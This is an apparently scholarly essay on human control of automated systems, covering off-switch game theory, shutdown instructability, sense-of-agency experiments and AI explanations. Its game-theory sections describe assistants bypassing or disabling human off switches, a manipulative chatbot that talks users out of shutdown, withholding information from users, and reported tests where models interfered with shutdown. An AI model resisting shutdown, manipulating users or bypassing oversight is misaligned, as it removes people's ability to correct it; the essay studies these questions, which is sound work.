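| The human's judgement | Robot 90% sure the action is good | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
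| Perfect | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| *β* = 10 | 6.58 | −1.66 |
| *β* = 100 | 2.04 | −3.97 |
| Coin toss | −0.50 | −4.45 |

A negative number means the robot does better by not waiting. The unsure robot still waits for a rather erratic human, but the confident one bypasses her once she stops more than about a tenth of the good actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its gain from waiting is

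*σ*² × (how sharply her willingness to allow the action rises with *U*) − |*μ*| × (the chance that she overrides its best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it for no reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

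An off switch is therefore less useful to a user who does not understand the situation, and the robot has less reason to leave it working. Sometimes this is appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot itself judges whether its user understands the situation. If it is certain but wrong about what she wants, it will take her attempts to correct it as evidence that she is confused.

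Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its user wants would struggle to find anything worth proposing to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident robots will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective, and that this trade-off gets worse as the number of actions a robot can choose from grows.

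### The file deletion game

In the off-switch game, the human has all the information the robot has. This is seldom true of people and the machines they want to be able to stop. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information that the other lacks.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but her AI assistant does not. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code (written for version 1.0) or modern code (written for 2.0), but the user does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides want the highest payoff. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0.

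| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff is then 1. They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to

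(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4

So an assistant that shares its user's goals may have a reason to bypass her even if she is perfectly rational. The policy works partly because, when the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern.

If the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer to her without loss, and if the machine knows everything she knows, it never needs to. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that, surprisingly, a machine may defer less to a human who knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for it to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so both are better off.

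This suggests that informing the user does not always give her more control. It makes her and the assistant more effective together, but sometimes the best use of her knowledge is to save it for the cases where it matters. Letting the assistant send her short messages can also make it defer less, though if it could tell her everything it sees, it could always defer without loss.

The user in these examples is good at working out what a request implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores the fact that the assistant chose to ask. Giving this user more information can lower the payoff for both her and the assistant, so a well-meaning assistant might have a reason to withhold it.

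### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show that obedience is only one of three conditions for a machine to be safe for anyone to use. They imagine a very capable chatbot whose makers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. A user who wants to stop has three different things to worry about.

- The chatbot might ignore her, perhaps by opening a new window and carrying on. *Obedience* requires that it certainly shuts down if she asks it to.
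- It might talk her out of asking. *Vigilance* is a condition on the user: she must ask for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the chatbot continue is worse for her on average than stopping it. The chatbot must not undermine this.
- It might make itself indispensable, so that stopping it would do her more harm than letting it go on. *Caution* requires that shutting it down would not, on average, leave her worse off than some neutral level.

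Carey and Everitt call a machine that meets all three conditions *shutdown instructable*, and they prove that on average it either benefits its user or does her no harm. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant user asks for shutdown and the obedient machine stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her average result is therefore at least as good as if the machine always stopped, and the caution condition guarantees that always stopping is no worse than neutral on average.

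A user can be vigilant without knowing much, because vigilance depends only on what she can observe. Ignorance need not endanger a vigilant user, but it makes the machine less useful to her. A florist who knows the odds but cannot tell one order from another expects to lose a dollar on each, so she is vigilant if she cancels every order. That keeps her safe but makes the software useless. As Carey and Everitt note, a user who knows more about what the machine will do can be vigilant while asking for shutdown less often.

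They compare this with what they call a *shutdown aligned* machine, which shuts down when it should without waiting to be asked, like the weapon that recognises children and calls off its own attack. If such a machine is also cautious, it too benefits its user. But one version of their chatbot manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she says, yet still shuts down whenever that is best for her, because it has worked out what she wants. If she then came to care only about being obeyed, it would still disobey her.

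Carey and Everitt give a precise form to the test that the contented lecturer's lights failed. A machine is *non-obstructive* if, after various changes in what its user wants and how she behaves, she would still be at least as well off with it running as with it shut down. They prove that a machine passes for every change that leaves her vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant. Guessing her wishes correctly does not alone guarantee that a machine passes.

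The conditions are hard to build into a machine because vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the user. Designers who could write that down could build a machine to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest more modest substitutes, such as training a machine to explain the consequences of its plans or to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. They also warn that "shutdown" can be hard to define. Switching off a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and may achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other systems.

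### What the games assume

Most versions of the off-switch game assume that the machine is trying to benefit its user, which may not be true of real systems. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some of the most advanced AI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies less on the machine's uncertainty and instead gives it a small set of separate goals. The paper proves that these goals make the machine accept correction in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

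Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why a machine with the right aim might still not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their game, where the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

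The original game also has no penalty for asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds one, along with a more realistic way for the machine to learn. The human tells the machine which of various options she prefers, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and it estimates her tastes from her answers. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 somewhat unreliable answers, a machine that used only its single best estimate never deferred to her, while machines that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. When asking carries a penalty, a machine that is certain of her tastes will not defer even to a perfectly rational human, because she can tell it nothing new.

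Most of these games last for one round, whereas people use machines repeatedly and cannot watch them all the time. Overman and Bayati therefore study a game with many steps. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. Both asking and overseeing can be burdensome. They prove that, under certain conditions on these burdens and on how the two sides' interests fit together, the agent can never benefit from acting more independently in a way that harms the human. They treat these conditions as specifications for the system's designers and do not expect them to hold on their own.

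They also leave out an ordinary off switch. If the agent acts without asking, the human cannot override it, because the game is meant for cases where forcing it to stop would be impractical or impossible. She can stop the agent only when it asks, so most of the control belongs to whoever set the costs before the system started running.

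## What makes people feel in control of an automated system?

The human in Overman and Bayati's game may well feel in control, because the agent keeps asking her what to do. A similar feeling may explain the intuition that a department controls lights it cannot turn off. Psychologists have found many things that strengthen or weaken the sense of agency, some of which have little to do with how much control a person has.

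### Two ways to measure the feeling

The simplest way to measure how much control people feel is to ask them, after a task, to rate how far they caused an event or had it under control. But by then they know how things turned out, which may affect their ratings, and they may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. The wording of the question also matters. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to turn left has in a sense caused the turn, but she might not say that the car was under her control.

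The other method doesn't ask people about control. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported that when people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they are. This did not happen when the movement was involuntary. Haggard called the effect *intentional binding*, and psychologists use it as an indirect sign of agency. They ask people to estimate the gap, or to watch a fast clock hand and report where it was when each event happened.

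Binding would be hard to fake, but it may not measure agency at all. Some researchers think it shows only that people think one event caused another. In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026) built a "ghost button" that a computer could lower as if an invisible finger were pressing it. A tone followed, and participants judged when they heard it. Binding appeared even though nobody had pressed the button, as it did in a separate experiment where people pressed a button themselves. Brain recordings suggested that the two cases depend partly on different processes.

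Roselli and colleagues interpret this as a *vicarious* sense of agency, a feeling of authorship for what another agent does. A sceptic could say the participants simply saw the button cause the tone. Either way, people can show binding for an event they had no part in. According to *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding is informative when two people act together but not when a person acts with a computer. That would make it least reliable for studying people's sense of control over automated systems.

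Ratings and binding can also move in opposite directions. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) asked people to stop a growing circle before it turned red, sometimes alone and sometimes with a computer partner that could also stop it. The researchers analyzed only the trials in which the participants stopped the circle themselves.

| 123 participants | Rated control (out of 100) | Reproduced gap, as a share of the real one |
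|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 98% |
| With Bobby | 63 | 91% |
| Only watching the circle stop | 32 | 110% |

With Bobby, people said they had less control but showed more binding. A second experiment with 102 people gave the same pattern, though the evidence for the change in binding was fairly weak in both. Bobby made no clear difference when it could only watch. Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect how people assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly they connect an action with its effect. People who only watched still gave themselves, on average, about a third of full control (bottom row).

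Neither method suits a decision made in a department meeting. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* criticises the field for concentrating on bodily movements and their effects and neglecting decisions. A lecturer who votes for new lights in March and sees them installed by September has made a difference, but asking her to estimate the time between the two would not measure it.

### Two experiments with opposite results

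In the best-known study of automation and agency, people felt less in control as a machine did more. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, the computer pointed it out, which left three steps. The researchers transferred these steps to the computer one at a time.

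| Automation | Chooses a new heading | Sets it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Low | Computer | Person | Person |
| High | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Participants had nine trials at each level. After each trial, they estimated the delay between the button press and a message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each additional step the computer took over, the ratings fell and the delay seemed longer.

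Participants pressed the same button at each of the lower three levels of automation, so the press itself cannot explain the differences between those levels. The press evidently felt less like their own doing when the computer had chosen the heading. Full automation is harder to compare, because nobody pressed anything and participants timed the gap from a green light and a sound instead. The level of automation made no significant difference when the gap was shortest, at 750 milliseconds.

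Berberian and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.84 between the ratings and the estimated gaps. But they calculated it for each person from only four levels, and two measures that both change steadily from one level to the next will nearly always correlate strongly.

Three years later, *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) reported the opposite result. Seventeen students used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square as fast as they could. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer secretly helped. Once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away.

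| Delay | Key presses ignored | Effect of the help on rated control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | None |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Higher |

The students felt more in control of the dot when they had help, even though the help worked by blocking many of their key presses. Only one of them noticed the blocking. At the shortest delay, the help did not improve their results, and their ratings of control stayed the same even though nearly a third of their key presses had no effect. A statistical analysis suggested that the help raised the ratings only by improving performance.

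The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Berberian's participants could see the computer taking over whole steps, whereas Wen's students were busy pressing keys throughout and didn't know they had help. But not knowing about the help cannot be the whole explanation. Tiebosch's master's thesis, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), cites a later experiment in which Inoue and colleagues told people about the help beforehand and still found that it increased their sense of agency.

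The amount of help a system gives may also affect how much control people feel. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, mention earlier work in which a little computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact but a lot reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals. People may need to do some of the work themselves before they can take credit for the result.

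### Judging control by results

Wen and colleagues think the students reasoned backwards from their success, which they call "goal-directed inference". Someone who controls the dot should reach the square quickly, so a student who reaches it quickly concludes that she controls the dot. The conclusion doesn't follow, but the reasoning often works. Suppose that she has no idea whether she is steering, that people who are steering succeed nine times in ten, and that people who aren't succeed one time in ten. Her success then makes it 90% likely that she was steering:

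0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Suppose a computer helps, so that everybody succeeds nine times in ten whether or not they are steering. The same calculation then gives 0.5, and she learns nothing from her success about whether she was steering. The better an automated system is at producing what its user wants, the less she can learn about her own control from getting it.

People can feel more in control after succeeding by luck. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants also steered a dot to a square, but the square switched unpredictably between white and blue, and its colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success or a failure. Participants acted almost the same way in successful and failed trials, yet they reported more control over the dot after a success. *Feeling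 in Control* likewise reports higher ratings on winning trials than on losing ones.

A 1965 experiment by the psychologists Herbert Jenkins and William Ward separated results from control even more clearly. Participants had two buttons and two lights, marked "Score" and "No Score". The buttons sometimes affected which light came on and sometimes did nothing. People's estimates of their control rose with how often "Score" lit up and were unrelated to how much control they had, even though they could have checked by comparing what happened when they pressed each button.

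The effect also appears in binding, where people aren't explicitly judging anything. Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli (2025) combined the results of earlier studies in *Feeling in control when things go well*. The Bial Foundation's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025) gives the total as 21 studies with more than a thousand participants. Binding occurred after both good and bad outcomes, but it was stronger after good ones, and also when people had freely chosen what to do.

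In some studies with painful or morally serious outcomes, however, binding was stronger when things went badly. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) found that people's implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations, but that they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI system. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, participants' ratings depended only on whether they acted freely or under orders, not on how well things turned out.

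Outside the laboratory, people can still feel generally capable after a machine fails them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most often, these users reported a stronger ability to shape their own lives. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had done so much for her overall.

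Such gains may be real, since a person who writes better emails may well get promoted. But Beacock and colleagues warn that the feeling may not match any lasting effect. They studied people who used chatbots every day, which leaves out anyone who had tried one and given up. The users were also talking about control over their lives, not over the chatbot, and many felt powerless about what AI would do to society.

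### Giving orders to a machine

People judge their control more accurately when they can easily see what difference they make. In the larger of Didion and colleagues' two online experiments, with 47 people in the analysis, a cartoon ghost moved left or right and won or lost points. Participants could choose the direction with an arrow key or leave it to chance by pressing the space bar. A synthetic voice then announced the direction, and the ghost moved.

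People generally said that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, but mostly said that they hadn't when they had pressed the space bar, whether or not they won points. So a good result did not create a sense of control here. This probably differs from Wen's experiment because everyone could tell what the arrow keys did, whereas the students whose dot was slow and did not always follow their commands could not keep track of those commands and had to judge mostly by their results.

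However, binding appeared between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, and choosing the direction made no difference to it. The smaller experiment, with 35 people, gave similar results for the final movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have an immediate feeling of agency over a computer's response to an order but not over its consequences, and that designers should therefore encourage users to stop and think about their responsibility. The lack of binding may not fully support this conclusion, because the interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, neither of which was the participant's own action.

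People's feelings are less consistent when a machine disobeys them for their own benefit. In *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments in which people told a robot which box to collect. Some robots picked a different box, worth either more points (which the researchers call helpful autonomy) or the same number.

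In the two earlier experiments, which also included obedient robots and robots that behaved at random, people felt more in control of the robots whose disobedience made no difference to the points. In the two later ones, which distinguished between avoiding losses and making gains, they felt more in control of the helpful robots. Woźniak and colleagues conclude that how much control people feel depends on the context in which they meet a robot, as well as on its autonomy. If the same is true of lights, staff who used to have a switch may feel less in control of a sensor than staff whose old lights never worked.

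People generally trusted helpful robots more, but their trust was unrelated to how much control they felt they had. A department could therefore trust its lights completely without feeling in control of them.

Who else is involved also seems to matter. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four household robots to 21 people and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much agency they would feel with each. A statistical model of the answers gives these differences in agency compared with a robot the user drives by remote control.

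| Robot | Difference in sense of agency |
|---|---|
| Acts alone after learning from the user | −0.87 |
| Acts alone on the manufacturer's program | −1.88 |
| A professional drives it remotely | −2.00 |

A stranger's involvement reduced people's feeling of control more than the robot's autonomy did. This resembles Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's claim that administrators who impose corridor lights on a department deprive the staff of control. But the participants only imagined using the robots, and the robot that learned from its user also came with a controller for taking over. They may have valued having taught it, being able to interrupt it, or both, so we can't tell from this whether staff would feel in control of the lights if they had a say in how they worked but no switch.

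### Unused buttons and dead dials

A means of intervening can help people who never use it. In experiments published around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to unpredictable bursts of loud noise. They gave some people a button that would stop the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they really had to. Those who never pressed it heard as much noise as people without a button, but afterwards they worked longer on insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes.

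They resemble Frankfurt's coasting driver. If the button worked, they were right to feel in control. But they benefited during a session in which nobody tested the button, so a dummy button would presumably have helped them just as much.

In a later experiment, William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow (1989) had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on panic attacks. They told the patients that turning a dial would reduce the gas whenever a light was on, but the dial did nothing. The light stayed on for ten patients and off for the other ten. Eight of the ten patients without the light reported a panic attack, compared with two of the ten who believed they had control.

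Dummy controls are also effective on screens. Kristen Vaccaro and her colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked, while others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't show what they expected, they often blamed themselves. Dummy controls suit feeds because users rarely know what they would have seen otherwise.

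A comforting sense of control can harm people who act on it. In a 2003 study, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and his colleagues asked traders at London investment banks to use three keys to push up a moving line on a screen. The researchers warned them that the line moved partly at random, but in fact the keys did nothing. Traders who thought they had more control over the line tended to earn less and score worse on managing risk. The study cannot show that the illusion caused their poor performance, but overconfidence is an obvious danger in trading.

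According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), illusions of control are common when people use machines, and designers should weigh the ethical problems against benefits such as keeping operators engaged. Such illusions could help, since operators who feel uninvolved may stop paying attention. But an operator kept alert by a dummy control will reach for it in an emergency. Finding that it doesn't work could be disastrous for a pilot, though it would do little harm to a panic patient given a dummy dial.

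### Changing oneself instead of the machine

People can also feel more in control without having, or even imagining, a button. In 1982 the psychologists Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder distinguished *primary control*, in which people change the world to suit themselves, from *secondary control*, in which they adjust themselves to the world. People may gain secondary control by learning to predict events, finding meaning in them, or identifying with a powerful person or group and sharing in its success.

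A lecturer who has automatic lights imposed on her corridor could learn the timer's pattern, decide that the lights are good for the planet, and come to think of the estates office as being on her side. She would probably feel better about the corridor, but calling this "secondary control" is misleading, because none of it changes what the lights do.

*A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026) applies the idea to people who delegate work to AI. It describes four ways that workers keep trying to maintain or restore personal control, each mixing primary and secondary control differently. Much depends on whether a worker's wish to delegate matches what her workplace allows or requires. Someone who wants to use AI but isn't allowed to may feel deprived of control, and so may someone who has to use it.

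This is a theory of how workers cope, and it explains why two people with the same software and the same powers might feel very different amounts of control. It also suggests a problem for managers who survey their staff, because a high score for feeling in control might mean either that workers can change what the software does or that they have got used to being unable to.

### Does the feeling show who has control?

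Tiebosch draws a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that the research supports the tracking condition for meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to people's reasons. When one of Wen's students pressed the wrong key, she had an immediate intention to turn the dot and a more distant one to reach the square. The computer ignored the immediate intention and followed the distant one, much as John's car ignored his foot on the accelerator. Tiebosch thinks that if control required a system to obey every command, the students should have felt less in control.

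He is right that the students' ratings were not simply a mistake, since with the computer's help they really could get the dot into the square sooner. But the help served only the goal that the experimenters had set:

She wants the dot in the square → it gets there sooner.
She wants to steer it away → the computer ignores her.

The students gained control over how quickly they reached the square but lost control over where else the dot could go. They had no reason to try moving it elsewhere, so their ratings could hardly reflect that loss.

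Berberian's results are a problem for Tiebosch, as he recognises. When the aircraft was fully automated, it still acted to avoid the collision, as the participants wanted, but they felt the least agency over it. He replies that the automation had removed them from the decision, and that they might have felt more agency if they could have approved or changed the heading. That is plausible, but the tracking condition doesn't require people to take part in each decision. If people felt less agency because they weren't involved, the feeling depends on something other than the system's responsiveness to reasons.

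Tiebosch also points to a driving experiment by Yun and colleagues in which automated steering reduced most drivers' sense of agency. One participant, who had no driving licence, felt more agency with it. Tiebosch suggests that this person cared mainly about getting along the road, while experienced drivers had detailed intentions that the steering interfered with. This is a good hypothesis, but it needs testing with more unlicensed drivers.

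The greatest problem is luck, which the tracking condition is meant to rule out. In Oishi's experiment, people felt more in control when the square happened to be the right colour, even though nothing made its colour respond to anyone's reasons. Sanderson's patients felt better with a dial that did nothing, because they falsely believed it worked.

The evidence therefore fits better with the view that the feeling of control is an unreliable guide. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes it as constructed and fallible. The feeling isn't always wrong, since Didion's participants could tell an arrow key from a space bar, and most people know whether they are steering a bicycle. It seems to fail mainly when people cannot trace the effects of their actions, which is often the case with automation.

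Together, these experiments suggest why the staff might seem to be in control, though none of them involved a department and its lights. The lights do what the staff want every time they walk in, the staff chose the system, and no outsider runs it. Each of these facts would probably strengthen their sense of control even if they had no way to get rid of the lights. The guest's complaint might then seem reasonable partly because everyone in the story is imagining a successful system, as Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio partly concede in their footnote.

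This would explain the intuition without showing that it is false. The staff can vote to replace the system, whatever made them feel in charge.

An experiment could show how much of the intuition depends on contentment. Researchers could describe Beth, who has a vote but no switch, and Dora, who has neither. They would tell half of the participants that both women like their lights and the other half that both dislike them. Everyone would then rate how much control each woman has over her lamp and over the choice of system. If participants rate both women higher when told they are content, they are crediting Dora with control she doesn't have, and probably overrating Beth's control too.

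## Do explanations give users real knowledge of how a system decides?

Beth and Dora understand their sensors because they learned all there was to know about them in a few days at the office. Few automated systems are that easy to learn, so lenders tell applicants why a model rejected their applications, and chatbots display their reasoning next to their answers. These explanations may give people knowledge of the mechanism, or only the feeling of having it. Whether the feeling is enough depends on what people need the knowledge for.

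### What there is to know about a machine

A user can know a system's purpose, the rule it follows, what it will do in new cases, and when it has made a mistake. The table compares a thermostat, a model that scores loan applications, and a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot.

| | Thermostat | Loan-scoring model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the room at 20°C | Lend to people who will repay | Give helpful answers, according to its developer |
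| Rule | Heat below 19.5°C, stop above 20.5°C | Add and subtract points | Billions of learned numbers |
| New cases | Easy to predict | Easy for anyone who has the points table | Predictable in outline, seldom word for word |
| Mistakes | The room feels cold | Bad loans show up eventually, wrong refusals don't | Obvious in some answers, hidden in others |

Knowing a system's rule does not always help people recognize its mistakes. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 30 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least 60. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment scores 50, so she can predict her refusal. But if she missed the payment because her bank's computers were down, the refusal is probably a mistake, and she couldn't learn that from the rule. The lender won't find out either, because it never sees whether the people it refused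 would have repaid.

With a language model, having the rule doesn't even help much with prediction. The developer has every number in the model, but people can't work out its answers by reading the numbers. They can run the model and see what it does, but that only shows them an answer once the model has produced it.

Each part of control requires different knowledge. To endorse a system, people need to know its purpose and how well it serves that purpose. To vote on it sensibly, they need some idea of how it will behave. To use an off switch well, they need to recognise mistakes in time. The florist could do this without knowing how her software worked.

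### Zippers and empty explanations

People overestimate how well they understand even simple devices. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start.

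Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, one cause may be that people feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or get from an AI, so the illusion may grow as answers become easier to get.

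People may also confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works. She probably wants to know how to pair it with her phone and has no interest in short-range radio waves. Similarly, a person who gets good results from a chatbot may feel she knows how it works.

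An explanation can produce this feeling even if it contains no information. In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people would often grant a small favour, such as letting someone go first at a photocopier, even when the only reason given was "because I have to make copies". Researchers call such explanations *placebic*, after the placebo.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations on 189 Americans who were learning when people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The participants practised on ten made-up cases and saw the best ages after each one. A third also received a real explanation, a third received a message with no new information, and the rest received neither. Everyone then worked through ten more cases without help, for a bonus that shrank with every year of error.

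Participants who received real explanations made smaller errors than those who received empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either other group. Empty explanations were no better than none. Yet participants found the real and empty explanations equally satisfying.

So a good explanation can teach people something, but asking whether they liked it won't show whether they learned from it. The experiment also didn't test whether people could notice the system making a mistake. An online calculator supplied the best ages, and its answers counted as correct by definition, so learning its rule was the same as learning the right answers.

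Explanations of single decisions can also make people overestimate how well they understand a model. In an earlier study by Michael Chromik and his colleagues, people who read such explanations felt that they understood a model but, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews other studies in which people generalized from an explanation of one decision to the whole model. For example, an applicant who is told that she was refused a loan because of a missed payment may conclude that nobody with a missed payment gets one, even though she would have been approved with an income of $45,000.

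### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

A user who can see the whole rule doesn't have to guess it from examples. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing the rule helps. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Some had no help. The others had a model that used either two features of a flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and they saw either its predictions alone or its formula as well. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions.

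For each flat, participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, so they had real knowledge of how the model worked. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although on ordinary flats most people would have done better to copy the model.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who were shown the formula could see the cause of the mistake, but they corrected the prediction less than people who were not shown the formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

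The other two experiments suggest why. In one, people estimated every price before they encountered the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out which flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The formula had apparently distracted people from the flat. The model in these experiments was far simpler than today's, but a more complicated one would only give people more to read. A warning that four hundred lilies is an unusual order would probably help the florist more than the formula behind the order.

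### Explanations written by AI

Language models can write fluent explanations of their answers, but these don't necessarily describe how the models reached them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates an AI model's answers to science and mathematics problems that few of them could have solved. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's *reasoning trace* (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

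| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns.) Random guessing would have been right half the time, so no explanation helped very much. An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

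Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their conclusion about traces seems too harsh, since the people who saw them made as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides. False trust, which the researchers measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47%. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

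Other recent studies measured how much people trusted or relied on an AI without checking whether it was accurate enough to justify this. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both people's trust in an AI system and their belief that they understood it, and this belief seemed to account for much of the increase in trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured people's behavior rather than asking them about their trust. Explanations giving a range of values that would have changed the result made people rely on the model more, but not when the researchers hid important features from them.

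*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes how an explanation can make people feel that they understand a system, and how they can mistake that feeling for an ability to intervene. Someone might keep asking a forecasting program why it predicts a bad outcome, as though knowing the reasons would let her change the outcome.

In *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 driving simulation study, participants felt less in control when an AI system helped to drive, and explanations partly restored their sense of control. The explanations worked best when they combined "proximal" and "distal" reasons. These probably resemble the near and distant reasons on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, such as a lorry braking ahead (near) and the aim of arriving safely (distant). The explanations had less effect when participants had stated what they intended and the outcome did not match.

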